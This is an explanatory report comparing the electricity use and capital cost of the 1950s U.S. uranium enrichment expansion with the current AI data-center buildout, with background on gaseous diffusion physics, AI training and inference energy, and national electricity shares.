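# Electricity and capital demands of the 1950s uranium enrichment expansion compared with the AI data-center buildout

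## The two buildouts and the question they raise

Between 1950 and 1956 the United States built up a nuclear weapons industry that, at its peak, used nearly 9 percent of the country's electricity. The federal government owned the plants and put them under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb factories from the Army in 1947 and held them until 1975. Most of the electricity went into enriching uranium at the wartime site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and at new sites in Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio.

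A few private companies are building data centers for artificial intelligence and, like the uranium enrichment program of the 1950s, ordering power by the gigawatt. The federal government paid for and owned the enrichment plants, while the data centers and their chips are privately funded and owned. Whether the government could pay for and own AI data centers depends partly on how the two efforts compare in size.

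### The AEC and its monopoly

Congress created the AEC in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The president appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and a general manager worked under them. Section 4 of the Act made it unlawful for any private person to own a plant for producing fissionable material, and made the Commission the "exclusive owner" of every such plant on behalf of the United States. Section 5 gave the Commission title to the material itself, with compensation for anyone who already owned some.

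The Commission's monopoly had limits. Laboratories could keep small research facilities that could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private firms could still own uranium ore, though they needed a license to transfer it once it was mined. The Commission could also hire companies to run its plants, on condition that they reported to it, accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran Oak Ridge and later Paducah on those terms. This arrangement is usually called government-owned, contractor-operated.

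The law was chiefly about enriched uranium and plutonium, which is produced in reactors. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and less than 1 percent uranium-235, the lighter isotope, and only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The AEC did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through a series of thousands of porous barriers. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Paducah Background*, the enriched uranium went first into nuclear weapons and military reactors, and later into fuel for commercial power plants.

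### October 1950 and January 1952

Until 1950 Oak Ridge had all of the country's diffusion capacity. The AEC was already expanding it, having approved one extra plant there in March 1949 and begun work on a second. The scale of the effort then changed because the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before many American officials had expected, and North Korea invaded the South in June 1950.

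History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study commissioned by the Department of Energy, describes what followed. On August 8, 1950, the National Security Council asked the AEC and the Defense Department how far they could raise production. Their joint working group started from a doubling and proposed 1,000 more diffusion stages, most of them away from Oak Ridge so that one attack could not stop the supply. President Truman approved the plan on October 9. Nine days later the commissioners chose Paducah, where the government already owned an old munitions works. Including three more plutonium reactors in South Carolina, the total cost was $1.4 billion. A draft government history in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents equates that sum with the total cost of all the facilities the Manhattan Project built during the war.

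The second decision came fifteen months later. The AEC's commissioners would have preferred to get more out of their existing plants, but Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for further expansion. Truman met with his advisers to settle the matter on January 16, 1952. According to notes of the meeting in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the President* (1952), Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, asked for 150 percent more enriched uranium and 50 percent more plutonium on top of the expansion already under way, at a cost of about $5 billion.

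With the plants already built or planned, the military would reach its minimum stockpile in 1965, and it hoped that spending $5 billion on new ones would move that date up to 1960. Lovett also argued that the explosive effect of a ton of TNT cost $1,700 with ordinary bombs and $23 with fissionable material. Charles Wilson, who directed defense mobilization, worried about copper and nickel and expected some limits on civilian production to stay in place longer. He came to support the plan after calling it more a substitution for other weapons than an increase. Nobody claimed that the plan would pay for itself. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, told the meeting that "we must not kid ourselves" about peacetime uses, because nobody would build plants of this kind for civilian purposes.

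Truman approved it anyway. The AEC added more diffusion plant at Oak Ridge and Paducah and, that August, chose Portsmouth for a third complex.

### What an AI data center is

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The computers are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and builders pack them tightly into metal cabinets. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview from a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, describes a standard Nvidia cabinet that is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A cabinet in a conventional data center commonly draws a tenth of that.

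The chips are crowded together because they have to exchange data. To train a model, a company feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them or more, after each batch. No single chip could get through the work. Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. So thousands of chips share each batch, and they must pool their results before the next step can start, which means a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle.

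xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, the H100 being an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick. The computing that goes into the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and two years at that rate turns 100,000 chips into 2.5 million. Companies can split a training run between sites, and some may do so to use spare power wherever they find it, but it adds points of failure. Epoch AI's guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for about two years.

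Running a finished model restricts where the chips can be located less than training one does. One copy of a large model is too big for one chip's memory, so it needs a cluster of neighboring chips, but different copies can be in different states. The copies also don't need to be near their users, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Companies put this work in giant sites too, mainly because it is easier to get land, permits and a very large power supply once than many times.

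The builders are mostly hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale. In February 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle planned more than $700 billion of AI-related capital spending for that year, according to Invezz's *Inside Big Tech’s $700B AI spend in 2026* (2026). Amazon's share was $200 billion. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic often use sites that other firms build. Crusoe is the developer of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI put the cost at $32 billion for construction and computing equipment. About 3,000 people were on that site in July 2025, while the AEC had planned on a peak construction force of 30,000 for Portsmouth. The difference partly reflects the fact that computing equipment is the biggest expense in an AI data center.

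The question of government ownership concerns only *frontier compute*, the part of this capacity that companies use to train and run the most advanced models. The $700 billion also covers cloud services and more ordinary AI work, so it overstates what a government would have to spend to buy only frontier compute. It is hard to say by how much, because outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips in a given building.

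### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and three kinds of dollar

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the total amount it uses over time. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, so it draws about 1 GW on average.

The 1950s Paducah plant drew 3 GW at its peak, according to the Department of Energy. Microsoft's Fairwater, the largest planned data center Epoch AI knew of when it wrote, would need about 3.3 GW. The two sites are similar in power, but whether they are similar in energy use depends on how many hours a year each runs at full load, which can't be determined from a company's announced gigawatts. A site's share of national electricity is the TWh it uses divided by the TWh the country generates. Dividing a data center's peak gigawatts by the country's average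 output overstates that share.

Cost can be measured in dollars of the day, inflation-adjusted dollars, or share of GDP. In a May 1952 letter to the Senate, now at the Truman Library, Truman wrote that the second expansion would cost about $4.2 billion, down from a first estimate of $5.4 billion. Those figures are in dollars of the day, without adjustment for inflation. Consumer prices have risen roughly twelvefold since 1952, so $4.2 billion then is about $50 billion in today's dollars. It was also a little over 1 percent of American GDP in 1952, and the same share of today's GDP would be something like $350 billion.

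The $50 billion and $350 billion figures differ because the economy has grown much faster than prices. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much steel, labor and machinery the program bought. The larger one better shows how heavy a burden the program was, which is what matters in judging whether a government could bear a similar one again.

Nominal dollars are misleading even over short periods. The $1.4 billion for the 1950 expansion may have matched the nominal cost of all the Manhattan Project's facilities, but it bought a good deal less because prices had risen by more than a third since 1944.

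The $4.2 billion was the total for a program that ran over several years, while the hyperscalers' $700 billion is for one year. The government's authority to spend also ran well ahead of its actual spending. Truman's letter asked for nearly $3.1 billion for fiscal 1953, but he expected only about $650 million to be spent that year. The rest would cover contracts and equipment orders that fell due later. Companies announcing AI campuses often likewise commit a large sum up front and spend it over years, so a fair comparison has to use annual spending for both buildouts.

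### Paying and owning

Whether the government could take on frontier compute depends on whether it could pay for it and whether it could own the machinery. The first question concerns how large the bill would be as a share of GDP, how long it would last, and what other spending it would displace. The second concerns whether the government could hold title to the machinery, find people to run it, and keep it up to date. A state can do either without the other. It can pay for computing it never owns, by renting it or by promising to buy a fixed amount. It can also own a plant and have a company run it, as the AEC did with Union Carbide. The AEC combined the two approaches at Paducah, where it owned the plant but bought part of its power from a station that a group of private utilities built nearby.

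The 1950s expansion is a closer precedent for the AI buildout than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Those two are the usual comparisons, and Epoch AI mentions both. The expansion was bigger than the Manhattan Project. By ICAAD's figures, the second round alone cost an estimated $4.9 billion, three and a half times as much as the wartime facilities, before adjusting for inflation. The expansion was also much less secret. Congress argued over it in an election year, and cities lobbied for or against the plants. Epoch AI doubts the Manhattan comparison on grounds of secrecy, because satellites can see gigawatt data centers. Apollo put no comparable load on the power grid.

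Electricity demand is the strongest reason for choosing the enrichment expansion as the comparison. Power made up 85 to 90 percent of a diffusion plant's running costs, so the AEC's planners looked for electricity before they looked for a site, roughly as data-center developers do now. The federal government also owned the whole industry, which was large enough to show up in national electricity statistics. No other American case combines government ownership with a load of that size in quite the same way.

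The comparison is weaker in two respects. In 1946 Congress had very little to take from anyone, because the Army had paid for the wartime plants and no private enrichment business existed. Today, frontier compute already belongs to some of the richest companies in the world, and they have paying customers for it.

The other difference is in the product. Dean pointed out in 1952 that enriched uranium would still be usable after five thousand years, so a government that had made enough could stop production and keep its stockpile. Computing time cannot be stored, so a government that owned frontier compute would have to keep running it and replacing the chips for as long as it wanted the capability.

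## Why enrichment and AI computing use so much electricity

A gaseous diffusion plant uses most of its electricity to pump gas, and an AI data center uses most of its electricity to run computers and keep them cool. Pushing a little gas through a barrier once or doing one calculation on a chip takes very little power, but both facilities repeat these steps so many times that their total use is large. Physics fixes the number of repetitions in gaseous diffusion within fairly narrow limits, while AI companies set theirs by deciding how large a model to train and how many people to offer it to.

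### One diffusion stage

The isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by mass. The AEC did this with uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas when warmed. All natural fluorine atoms have the same mass, so two molecules of the gas differ in mass only if their uranium atoms do. A molecule containing uranium-235 has a mass of 349 units, compared with 352 for one containing uranium-238.

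At a given temperature, the lighter molecules move slightly faster on average. The ratio of the two speeds is the square root of 352/349, or 1.00429. The lighter molecules therefore strike a wall full of tiny holes a little more often, and a slightly larger share of them gets through. At best, one pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.00429, which is called the maximum separation factor.

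Jordan (1967), the plant's superintendent, explained to an Army seminar in *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* how a stage uses this difference in speed. The wall is a porous barrier with holes so small that molecules pass through without hitting one another. If they collide inside the holes, the gas flows as a single stream and the difference in speed disappears. The holes must therefore be about 100 angstroms wide, or a hundred-thousandth of a millimeter. So little gas gets through such small holes that a plant needs acres of barrier and a strong pressure difference to force the gas across it.

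The barrier sits inside a large cylindrical vessel called the diffuser. Operators set the pressures so that half of the gas crosses the barrier. That half is slightly richer in uranium-235 but comes out at low pressure, so a compressor much like the one in a jet engine has to squeeze it before it can enter the next stage. The other half goes back to the stage below and also needs some recompression. An electric motor drives each compressor. Compression heats the gas, so every stage also has a cooler, and almost all the electricity that goes into the motors ends up as waste heat. At Paducah the AEC circulated 500 million gallons of water a day.

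The gas also corrodes most common metals and reacts with water, so a small leak of damp air can clog the barrier. Builders therefore had to make thousands of stages airtight and use resistant metals such as nickel, one of the materials Charles Wilson had worried about in 1952.

### From one stage to three thousand

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, or 7 atoms for every 993 of uranium-238. Uranium enriched to 90 percent has 9 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-238. To reach 90 percent, a cascade, which is a long chain of stages, has to increase this ratio by a factor of about 1,277. Each stage multiplies the ratio by a number barely above 1.

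One perfect stage would take the gas from 0.700 percent to 0.703 percent. A hundred would bring it to about 1.1 percent and a thousand to about 34 percent. The least number of stages that could reach 90 percent is the logarithm of 1,277 divided by the logarithm of 1.00429:

7.15 / 0.00428 ≈ 1,670 stages

Jordan put the actual number of stages at about 3,000. Part of the difference arises because each stage lets half of the gas through. As the lighter molecules leave, the gas behind the barrier becomes poorer in uranium-235, and so does the gas that crosses next. A stage reaches the maximum gain only if it lets through a tiny fraction of the gas. With half crossing, the gain falls to 69 percent of the maximum, or about 0.3 percent per stage, according to *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, a chapter of the Smyth report, the government's 1945 public account of the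 bomb project. Flaws in the barrier and gas diffusing back through it reduce the gain further. Jordan's 3,000 stages and the Smyth report's estimate of 4,000 stages for 99 percent uranium-235 both imply an average gain of 0.24 percent, so the two figures support each other.

The three thousand motors need gigawatts because the stages must pump far more gas than leaves the plant as product. Half of the gas entering each stage goes back down, so most of the uranium that leaves the top has been recycled many times. The Smyth report estimates that each liter of product may require pumping 100,000 liters of gas through the first stage's barriers. The flow falls quickly in higher stages because there is less uranium-238 to carry along.

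According to Abajian and Fishman's 1973 article *Supplying enriched uranium*, the separation a device achieves is proportional to the gas flowing through it times the square of the amount by which its separation factor exceeds 1. For diffusion, that square is about 0.000018. If the factor were twice as far above 1, a plant could do the same work with a quarter of the gas flow.

A centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier molecules crowd toward the outside, reaches a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. Abajian and Fishman estimated that a centrifuge plant would use only 10 to 15 percent as much power as a diffusion plant of similar capacity. They had a stake in the comparison, because they worked for a company with an AEC contract to develop centrifuge parts. But the physics supports them, and it suggests that the AEC's huge load came more from its method than from uranium enrichment itself. The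 AEC had no practical alternative in 1950. American engineers had tried centrifuges during the war and found them unsuitable, and a much better design, by the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe, became public only in 1960.

A cascade also has to run continuously. After starting one, operators wait until every stage holds gas of the right enrichment before they draw off product, and they have to wait again after a shutdown. The plants therefore used power at a nearly constant rate.

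### Counting separative work

Enriching a lot of uranium slightly can take as much effort as enriching a little uranium a great deal, so the industry needed a unit for the effort itself. The separative work unit (SWU) is that unit. It rests on a value function, which gives a number to each kilogram of uranium according to how far its isotopes are from an even mixture. If x is the fraction of uranium-235, the value is:

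V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. Physicists chose this formula so that the work a stage does depends on its gas flow and separation factor but not on the gas's enrichment. A plant's separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the total value of what went in.

Suppose the plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent uranium-235, a usual grade for weapons, from natural uranium, and its tails (the depleted leftover) still contain 0.3 percent uranium-235. Balancing the uranium-235 going in and out gives about 225.5 kg of feed and 224.5 kg of tails.

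| Stream | Mass | Uranium-235 | Value per kg | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 kg | 93% | 2.22 | 2 |
| Tails | 224.5 kg | 0.3% | 5.77 | 1,296 |
| Feed | 225.5 kg | 0.711% | 4.87 | 1,098 |

The work is 2 + 1,296 − 1,098, or 200 SWU. Almost all of the gain in value is in the tails, because the plant has to strip a little uranium-235 out of a very large amount of uranium to get one kilogram of product. Operators can use less ore by using more electricity, or the reverse. If they strip the tails to 0.2 percent, they need 182 kg of feed, but the work rises to about 236 SWU.

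The best figures for electricity per SWU come from after the 1950s. In 1970 GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reviewed the AEC's design for a hypothetical new diffusion plant that would produce 8.75 million SWU a year on a constant 2,400 megawatts, or about 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU. (GAO printed the plant's power in "megawatt hours", but only megawatts fit the AEC's price.) The three existing plants were less efficient. They could produce 17.2 million SWU a year on 6,000 megawatts, or about 3,060 kWh per SWU, by Abajian and Fishman's figures.

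Producing one kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium took 480,000 to 610,000 kWh, about as much as 45 to 60 American homes use in a year. It probably took more in the mid-1950s, because Union Carbide spent the rest of the decade replacing equipment to get more separative work out of the plants.

### From the chip to the whole building

Training and using an AI model both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. A recent large training run takes about 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Nothing like the separation factor in enrichment determines this total. Developers have kept raising it because larger runs have produced more capable models.

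Nvidia's H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. The newer B200 draws 1,000 watts, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compares to the average draw of an American household. But chips account for less than half of a data center's electricity use. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.03 to cover other hardware, such as network switches, and then by 1.2 to cover cooling and power conversion losses. One H100 at full load thus requires about 1,700 watts from the building's supply. About 41 percent goes to the chip, 42 percent to the other hardware and 17 percent to cooling and conversion. For a newer Nvidia system, Epoch AI uses a single multiplier of 2.5, which is close to the two H100 multipliers combined.

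Chips turn their electricity into heat, as compressors do, but in a much smaller space. Fans and air conditioning are enough for an ordinary data center, but they can't remove such concentrated heat fast enough in a modern AI data center. Instead, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it toward the outside. Epoch AI explains that some sites then evaporate water in a cooling tower, while others blow air over refrigerator coils and use much less water.

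### Training a model and answering users

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, roughly what 29,000 American homes use in a year. It started from 246 million hours of H100 time at 700 watts per chip, applied the two multipliers, and assumed that the hardware drew about three-quarters of its peak power on average. The estimate could be well off because xAI's public statements about the run are vague. By Epoch AI's count, the Grok 4 run was the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations, which works out to about two trillionths of a joule per calculation.

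At 2,400 to 3,060 kWh per SWU, 310 GWh would have been enough to produce 500 to 650 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent. The three diffusion plants of the early 1970s, running at full capacity, would have used that much electricity in a little over two days. A single training run therefore uses little electricity compared with the enrichment program, even though the data centers companies now build for AI are as large as the diffusion plants.

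Besides the final training run, developers use computing for experiments, failed attempts and models they never release. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures, including OpenAI, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research spending on computing. If xAI was similar, developing Grok 4 and related unreleased models would have taken more than 1.2 TWh, which is still small compared with the electricity use of a large diffusion plant.

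The rest of the electricity goes mostly to answering users. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) gathered 134 published energy estimates and adjusted them to count the same parts of the data center. A short chat answer used an estimated 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), and five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots agreed to within a factor of 1.8. ChatGPT handled about a billion messages a day in December 2024. If each message got a short answer, a year of messages at that rate would use about 124 GWh, less than half the electricity used to train Grok 4.

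Heavy use is no longer typically chat, however. An answer from a model that reasons at length before replying takes about 4.7 Wh, and an AI agent's task takes about 150 Wh, or 440 times as much as a short answer. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and on each call the model processes the growing record of the work again. Bahi's example of a fairly busy day includes twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, a long document, two images and one agent task. It uses 176 Wh, 85 percent of it for the agent task. If a billion people did this every day, they would use 64 TWh a year, an average of 7.3 GW and about 200 times the energy of the Grok 4 run.

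The agent figure of 150 Wh is the weakest of these numbers. It comes from one analyst's own usage logs, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and depends on how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed, which no company discloses. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reproduces a separate International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of 50 Wh for an agentic request with reasoning. That estimate counts only the chips, and adding the rest of the building raises it to roughly 85 to 120 Wh, so 150 Wh is at least the right order of magnitude.

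Industry totals also suggest that running AI models uses more electricity than training them. AI-focused data centers used about 155 TWh worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA, and training Grok 4 took about 0.2 percent of that amount. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier. At 71 percent average use, 1.9 GW would consume about 12 TWh a year, nearly forty times the electricity used to train Grok 4. Some of that goes to OpenAI's research, but outsiders can't see how much. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post, quotes the IEA as saying that the balance has "already shifted decisively from training to inference" (running a finished model).

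### Where the efficiency gains went

Both industries have become much more efficient, but for long periods this did not reduce their electricity use. Jordan said that the new diffusion plants of the 1950s cost $1.9 billion and would have cost nearly $6 billion with the wartime design. Better barriers and compressors made most of the difference. He estimated that the improvements also saved about $400 million a year in running costs. His employer had developed many of them, and his estimate of what the wartime design would have cost could not be tested because those plants were never built. But he called it conservative, and the improvement would still be large if he was off by a billion or two.

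With a better barrier, the AEC could either enrich more uranium with the same power or enrich the same amount with less. During the 1950s the military wanted more than the plants could produce, so the AEC used the gains to raise output. By the early 1960s the pressure to produce more had eased, and the operators concentrated on lowering the cost per SWU. When demand from nuclear power stations grew in the 1970s, the AEC again focused on raising output. It planned to spend $630 million on improved barriers, which would raise capacity by a third, and another $220 million to push more gas through the cascades. The second step would have added 21 percent to capacity and 1,330 megawatts to the load.

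AI is still at the stage the AEC was at in the 1950s, with electricity use growing despite gains in efficiency. Google reported that it cut the energy used by its median text prompt 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Cheaper answers made it practical to give free users longer ones and to run agents that call a model hundreds of times. Epoch AI estimates that the power drawn by the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year. Their computing has grown faster, roughly fivefold a year, but more efficient chips and longer runs have limited the growth in power.

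The AEC had one customer, which could eventually have enough bombs. It is much less clear how much AI computing would be enough, so efficiency gains alone are unlikely to reduce data centers' electricity use soon.

### Electricity's share of the cost

At 0.45 cents per kWh, electricity for the plant in the AEC's 1970 design would have cost about $95 million a year. Other running costs, including maintenance and research, would have come to $16 million. Electricity would therefore have made up 86 percent of running costs, which fits History Associates' finding of 85 to 90 percent.

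But running costs leave out the cost of building the plant. The AEC proposed to charge $28.70 per SWU, a price meant to cover running costs, construction, taxes and a commercial profit. Electricity accounted for about $10.80 of that, or 38 percent. Abajian and Fishman put electricity's share for diffusion as high as 40 to 50 percent. A comparison with AI should use the full cost, because chips make up most of the cost of a data center and running costs exclude them.

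The best figure for AI comes from Epoch AI's model of a typical data center with 1 GW of computing equipment. Owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the hardware and buildings spread over their useful lives. The electricity bill is about $590 million a year, assuming that cooling and power conversion add 14 percent to the load, the equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh.

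| | Diffusion plant, 1970 design (1970 dollars) | AI data center with 1 GW of computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Average power draw | 2.4 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Electricity per year | 21 TWh | 7.1 TWh |
| Price per kWh | 0.45 cents | 8.34 cents |
| Electricity bill per year | $95 million | $590 million |
| Full cost per year | $250 million | $8.5 billion |
| Electricity's share of full cost | 38% | 7% |

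Electricity's 7 percent share depends on how long the chips last. If companies replaced them every three years, the full cost would be about $13 billion a year and the share would fall to between 4 and 5 percent. If the chips lasted seven years, the share would be about 8 percent. IFP, using an older chip and a four-year life, estimated power costs at about 5 percent of the yearly capital cost. Epoch AI put the total cost of the Grok 4 run at $490 million. At 8 to 20 cents per kWh, electricity would have been $25 million to $62 million of that, or 5 to 13 percent.

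Electricity is a small share of the cost of AI computing because data centers spend so much on everything else, even though they pay more for power than the AEC did. Consumer prices have risen roughly eightfold since 1970, so the AEC's 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour was less than 4 cents in today's money, and AI data centers pay more than twice that. For each dollar of full cost, adjusted for inflation, the diffusion plant would have used about twelve times as much electricity as the AI data center. Two programs with the same load in gigawatts can therefore have very different total costs, and a government that could afford an enrichment program with the AEC's electricity demand could not necessarily afford AI computing with the same demand.

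The two shares also explain why the builders looked for different things in a power supply. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a SWU from the 1970 plant by 38 percent and the cost of a year of AI computing by 7 percent. The AEC therefore had good reason to choose sites with cheap power and bargain hard over the rate. An AI company loses more by waiting for power than by paying a high rate for it. If a late power connection left a finished 1 GW site idle for a month, the owner would waste about $660 million, more than the site would pay for electricity in a whole year.

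## Shares of national electricity, then and now

Data centers of all kinds use 5 or 6 percent of American electricity today, compared with the AEC's peak of almost 9 percent in 1956. AI accounts for perhaps a quarter or a third of data-center use, but it is the fastest-growing part. The AEC and data-center shares are hard to compare directly because the AEC was a single buyer on a grid that doubled in about nine years, while data centers are a whole industry on a grid that had barely grown for a decade before AI took off.

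### The AEC's share from 1950 to 1970

A Census Bureau table of American electricity use from 1902 to 1970 has a column for nuclear energy, which in the 1950s meant the AEC's plants. They used 3.8 TWh in 1950, or 1.0 percent of the national total of 396 TWh. In 1953 they used 14.7 TWh, or 2.8 percent of 522 TWh. Then the new enrichment plants started up, and the AEC's use nearly doubled in 1954 and again in 1955.

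The enrichment program's electricity use peaked in 1956 at 60.7 TWh, an average draw of 6.9 GW and 8.8 percent of the national total of 689 TWh. The date fits the construction schedule, because the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told Congress that July that every plant in the 1952 program was complete and in operation.

The share then fell to 6.7 percent in 1960 (56.9 TWh out of 849) and 1.2 percent in 1970 (19.7 out of 1,642). It fell until 1960 mostly because the rest of the country used more electricity. From 1956 to 1960, the AEC's use dropped by only 6 percent, while the national total rose by 23 percent. In the 1960s, the AEC cut its use by about two-thirds.

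The nuclear column covers every AEC site, including the plutonium reactors in Washington State and South Carolina, so 8.8 percent overstates the share that went to enrichment. The three diffusion plants would have used about 53 TWh in 1956, or 7.6 percent of the national total, if they were already running at their early-1970s load of 6 GW.

The Census Bureau's national total also includes electricity lost on the way to customers, about 60 TWh in 1956. Estimates of data centers' share usually divide by the electricity customers use, which excludes these losses. Calculated that way, the AEC's peak share was 9.6 percent, the fairer number to compare with data centers' share today.

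### Two other figures in circulation

Richard Rhodes wrote in *Dark Sun*, his history of the hydrogen bomb, that the AEC consumed 6.7 percent of American electric power by 1957, according to a passage reproduced in a reader's notes, *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. In the Census Bureau's data, the AEC's share was 8.2 percent in 1957 and did not fall to 6.7 percent until 1960. Rhodes or his source may have attached the 1960 figure to the wrong year. Or he may have meant only the diffusion plants, since 6.7 percent of the 1957 total is 48 TWh, or an average of 5.5 GW, a plausible load for those plants alone.

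In August 1945, when Oak Ridge's electricity consumption was highest, the whole site used about 200 million kWh, or 0.9 percent of the about 22.7 billion kWh the United States was generating each month. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, used these records to check a much larger figure from Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who headed the Manhattan District. Nichols wrote in 1987 that wartime Oak Ridge had used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the country, and a Department of Energy booklet repeated the claim.

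Reed suspects Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplied Oak Ridge. The site's lines could deliver 310 megawatts, about 12 percent of TVA's generating capacity at the end of the war. The Census Bureau's figure for nuclear production at all sites in 1945 is 1.1 percent of national electricity, which supports Reed's correction. The nuclear program's share never exceeds 10 percent in the Bureau's data up to 1970, with or without line losses.

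### What data centers use now

An official table lists the AEC's electricity consumption in its own column, but nobody measures the electricity that American data centers use. According to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, federal surveys of utilities divide customers only into broad classes such as residential and commercial. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics office, launched voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington State and the Northern Virginia area, asking each for the energy use of at least one data center (EIA, 2026).

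The most detailed estimate available of U.S. data-center electricity use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report combines counts of the computing equipment that manufacturers ship with estimates of how long it lasts and how much power it draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. It estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of national consumption. It also estimates that use grew 22 percent in 2025 and will grow 29 percent in 2026, which works out to about 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026.

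The US used 4,216 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the EIA expects it to use 4,306 TWh in 2026, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). Data centers' share would therefore be 5.6 percent in 2025 and 7.0 percent in 2026.

The 2026 figure looks a little high. Berkeley estimates that data centers alone will add 68 TWh this year, but the EIA expects sales to the whole commercial sector, which includes most data centers as well as shops and offices, to rise by 54 TWh. Both could be right if other commercial customers are using less, or if many new data centers generate their own power, which utility sales don't include. The Berkeley forecast also relied on shipment data from late 2025, so it could not account for later delays.

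A Harvard-led study in *Nature Sustainability* based its estimate on buildings instead of equipment. The researchers located 403 hyperscale data centers and estimated that they used 82 TWh from May 2024 to April 2025, with a range of 68 to 99, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study* (2026). That is less than half the Berkeley figure, but it is better treated as a minimum because the researchers left out smaller data centers and any hyperscale site they could not verify. In Virginia, the sites they counted accounted for about 15 percent of electricity sales, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest supplier, said 28 percent of its Virginia sales went to data centers.

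### The part that is AI

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimates that AI uses 15 to 25 percent of data-center electricity, according to ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026). That would be 35 to 59 TWh of the 234 TWh that American data centers used in 2025. The share is larger in the IEA's world figures, where AI-focused sites used nearly a third of the 485 TWh that all data centers consumed in 2025. The same fraction of the American total would be about 75 TWh. The estimates may differ because EPRI counts AI workloads, while the IEA counts whole buildings designed for AI.

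On these figures, AI used 1 to 2 percent of American electricity in 2025. That is probably still below the AEC's share in 1953, before the new plants were running, and is far below its share in 1956.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers worldwide will triple between 2025 and 2030, while use by conventional ones will rise by 40 percent. For the United States, Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55 percent of data-center electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh. Cooling and power losses at AI sites would add about 14 percent, bringing the total to roughly 405 TWh. Ordinary computing would use the rest, so the rise in data centers' share of national electricity cannot be attributed entirely to AI.

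### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to use 464 TWh in 2028, which would be 9 or 10 percent of national use, and 649 TWh in 2030. Their range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, found by setting every uncertain assumption to its lowest or highest value at once. The assumption with the largest effect is how heavily the chips are used. They assume that by 2030 AI servers answering users will run at 20 percent of their maximum on average, because companies have to install enough for the busiest hours, and that an idle server draws 20 percent of its rated power. Raising both numbers to 30 percent increases the 2030 forecast to 782 TWh. Industry experts disagree about the right values, and there is little measured data to settle the question.

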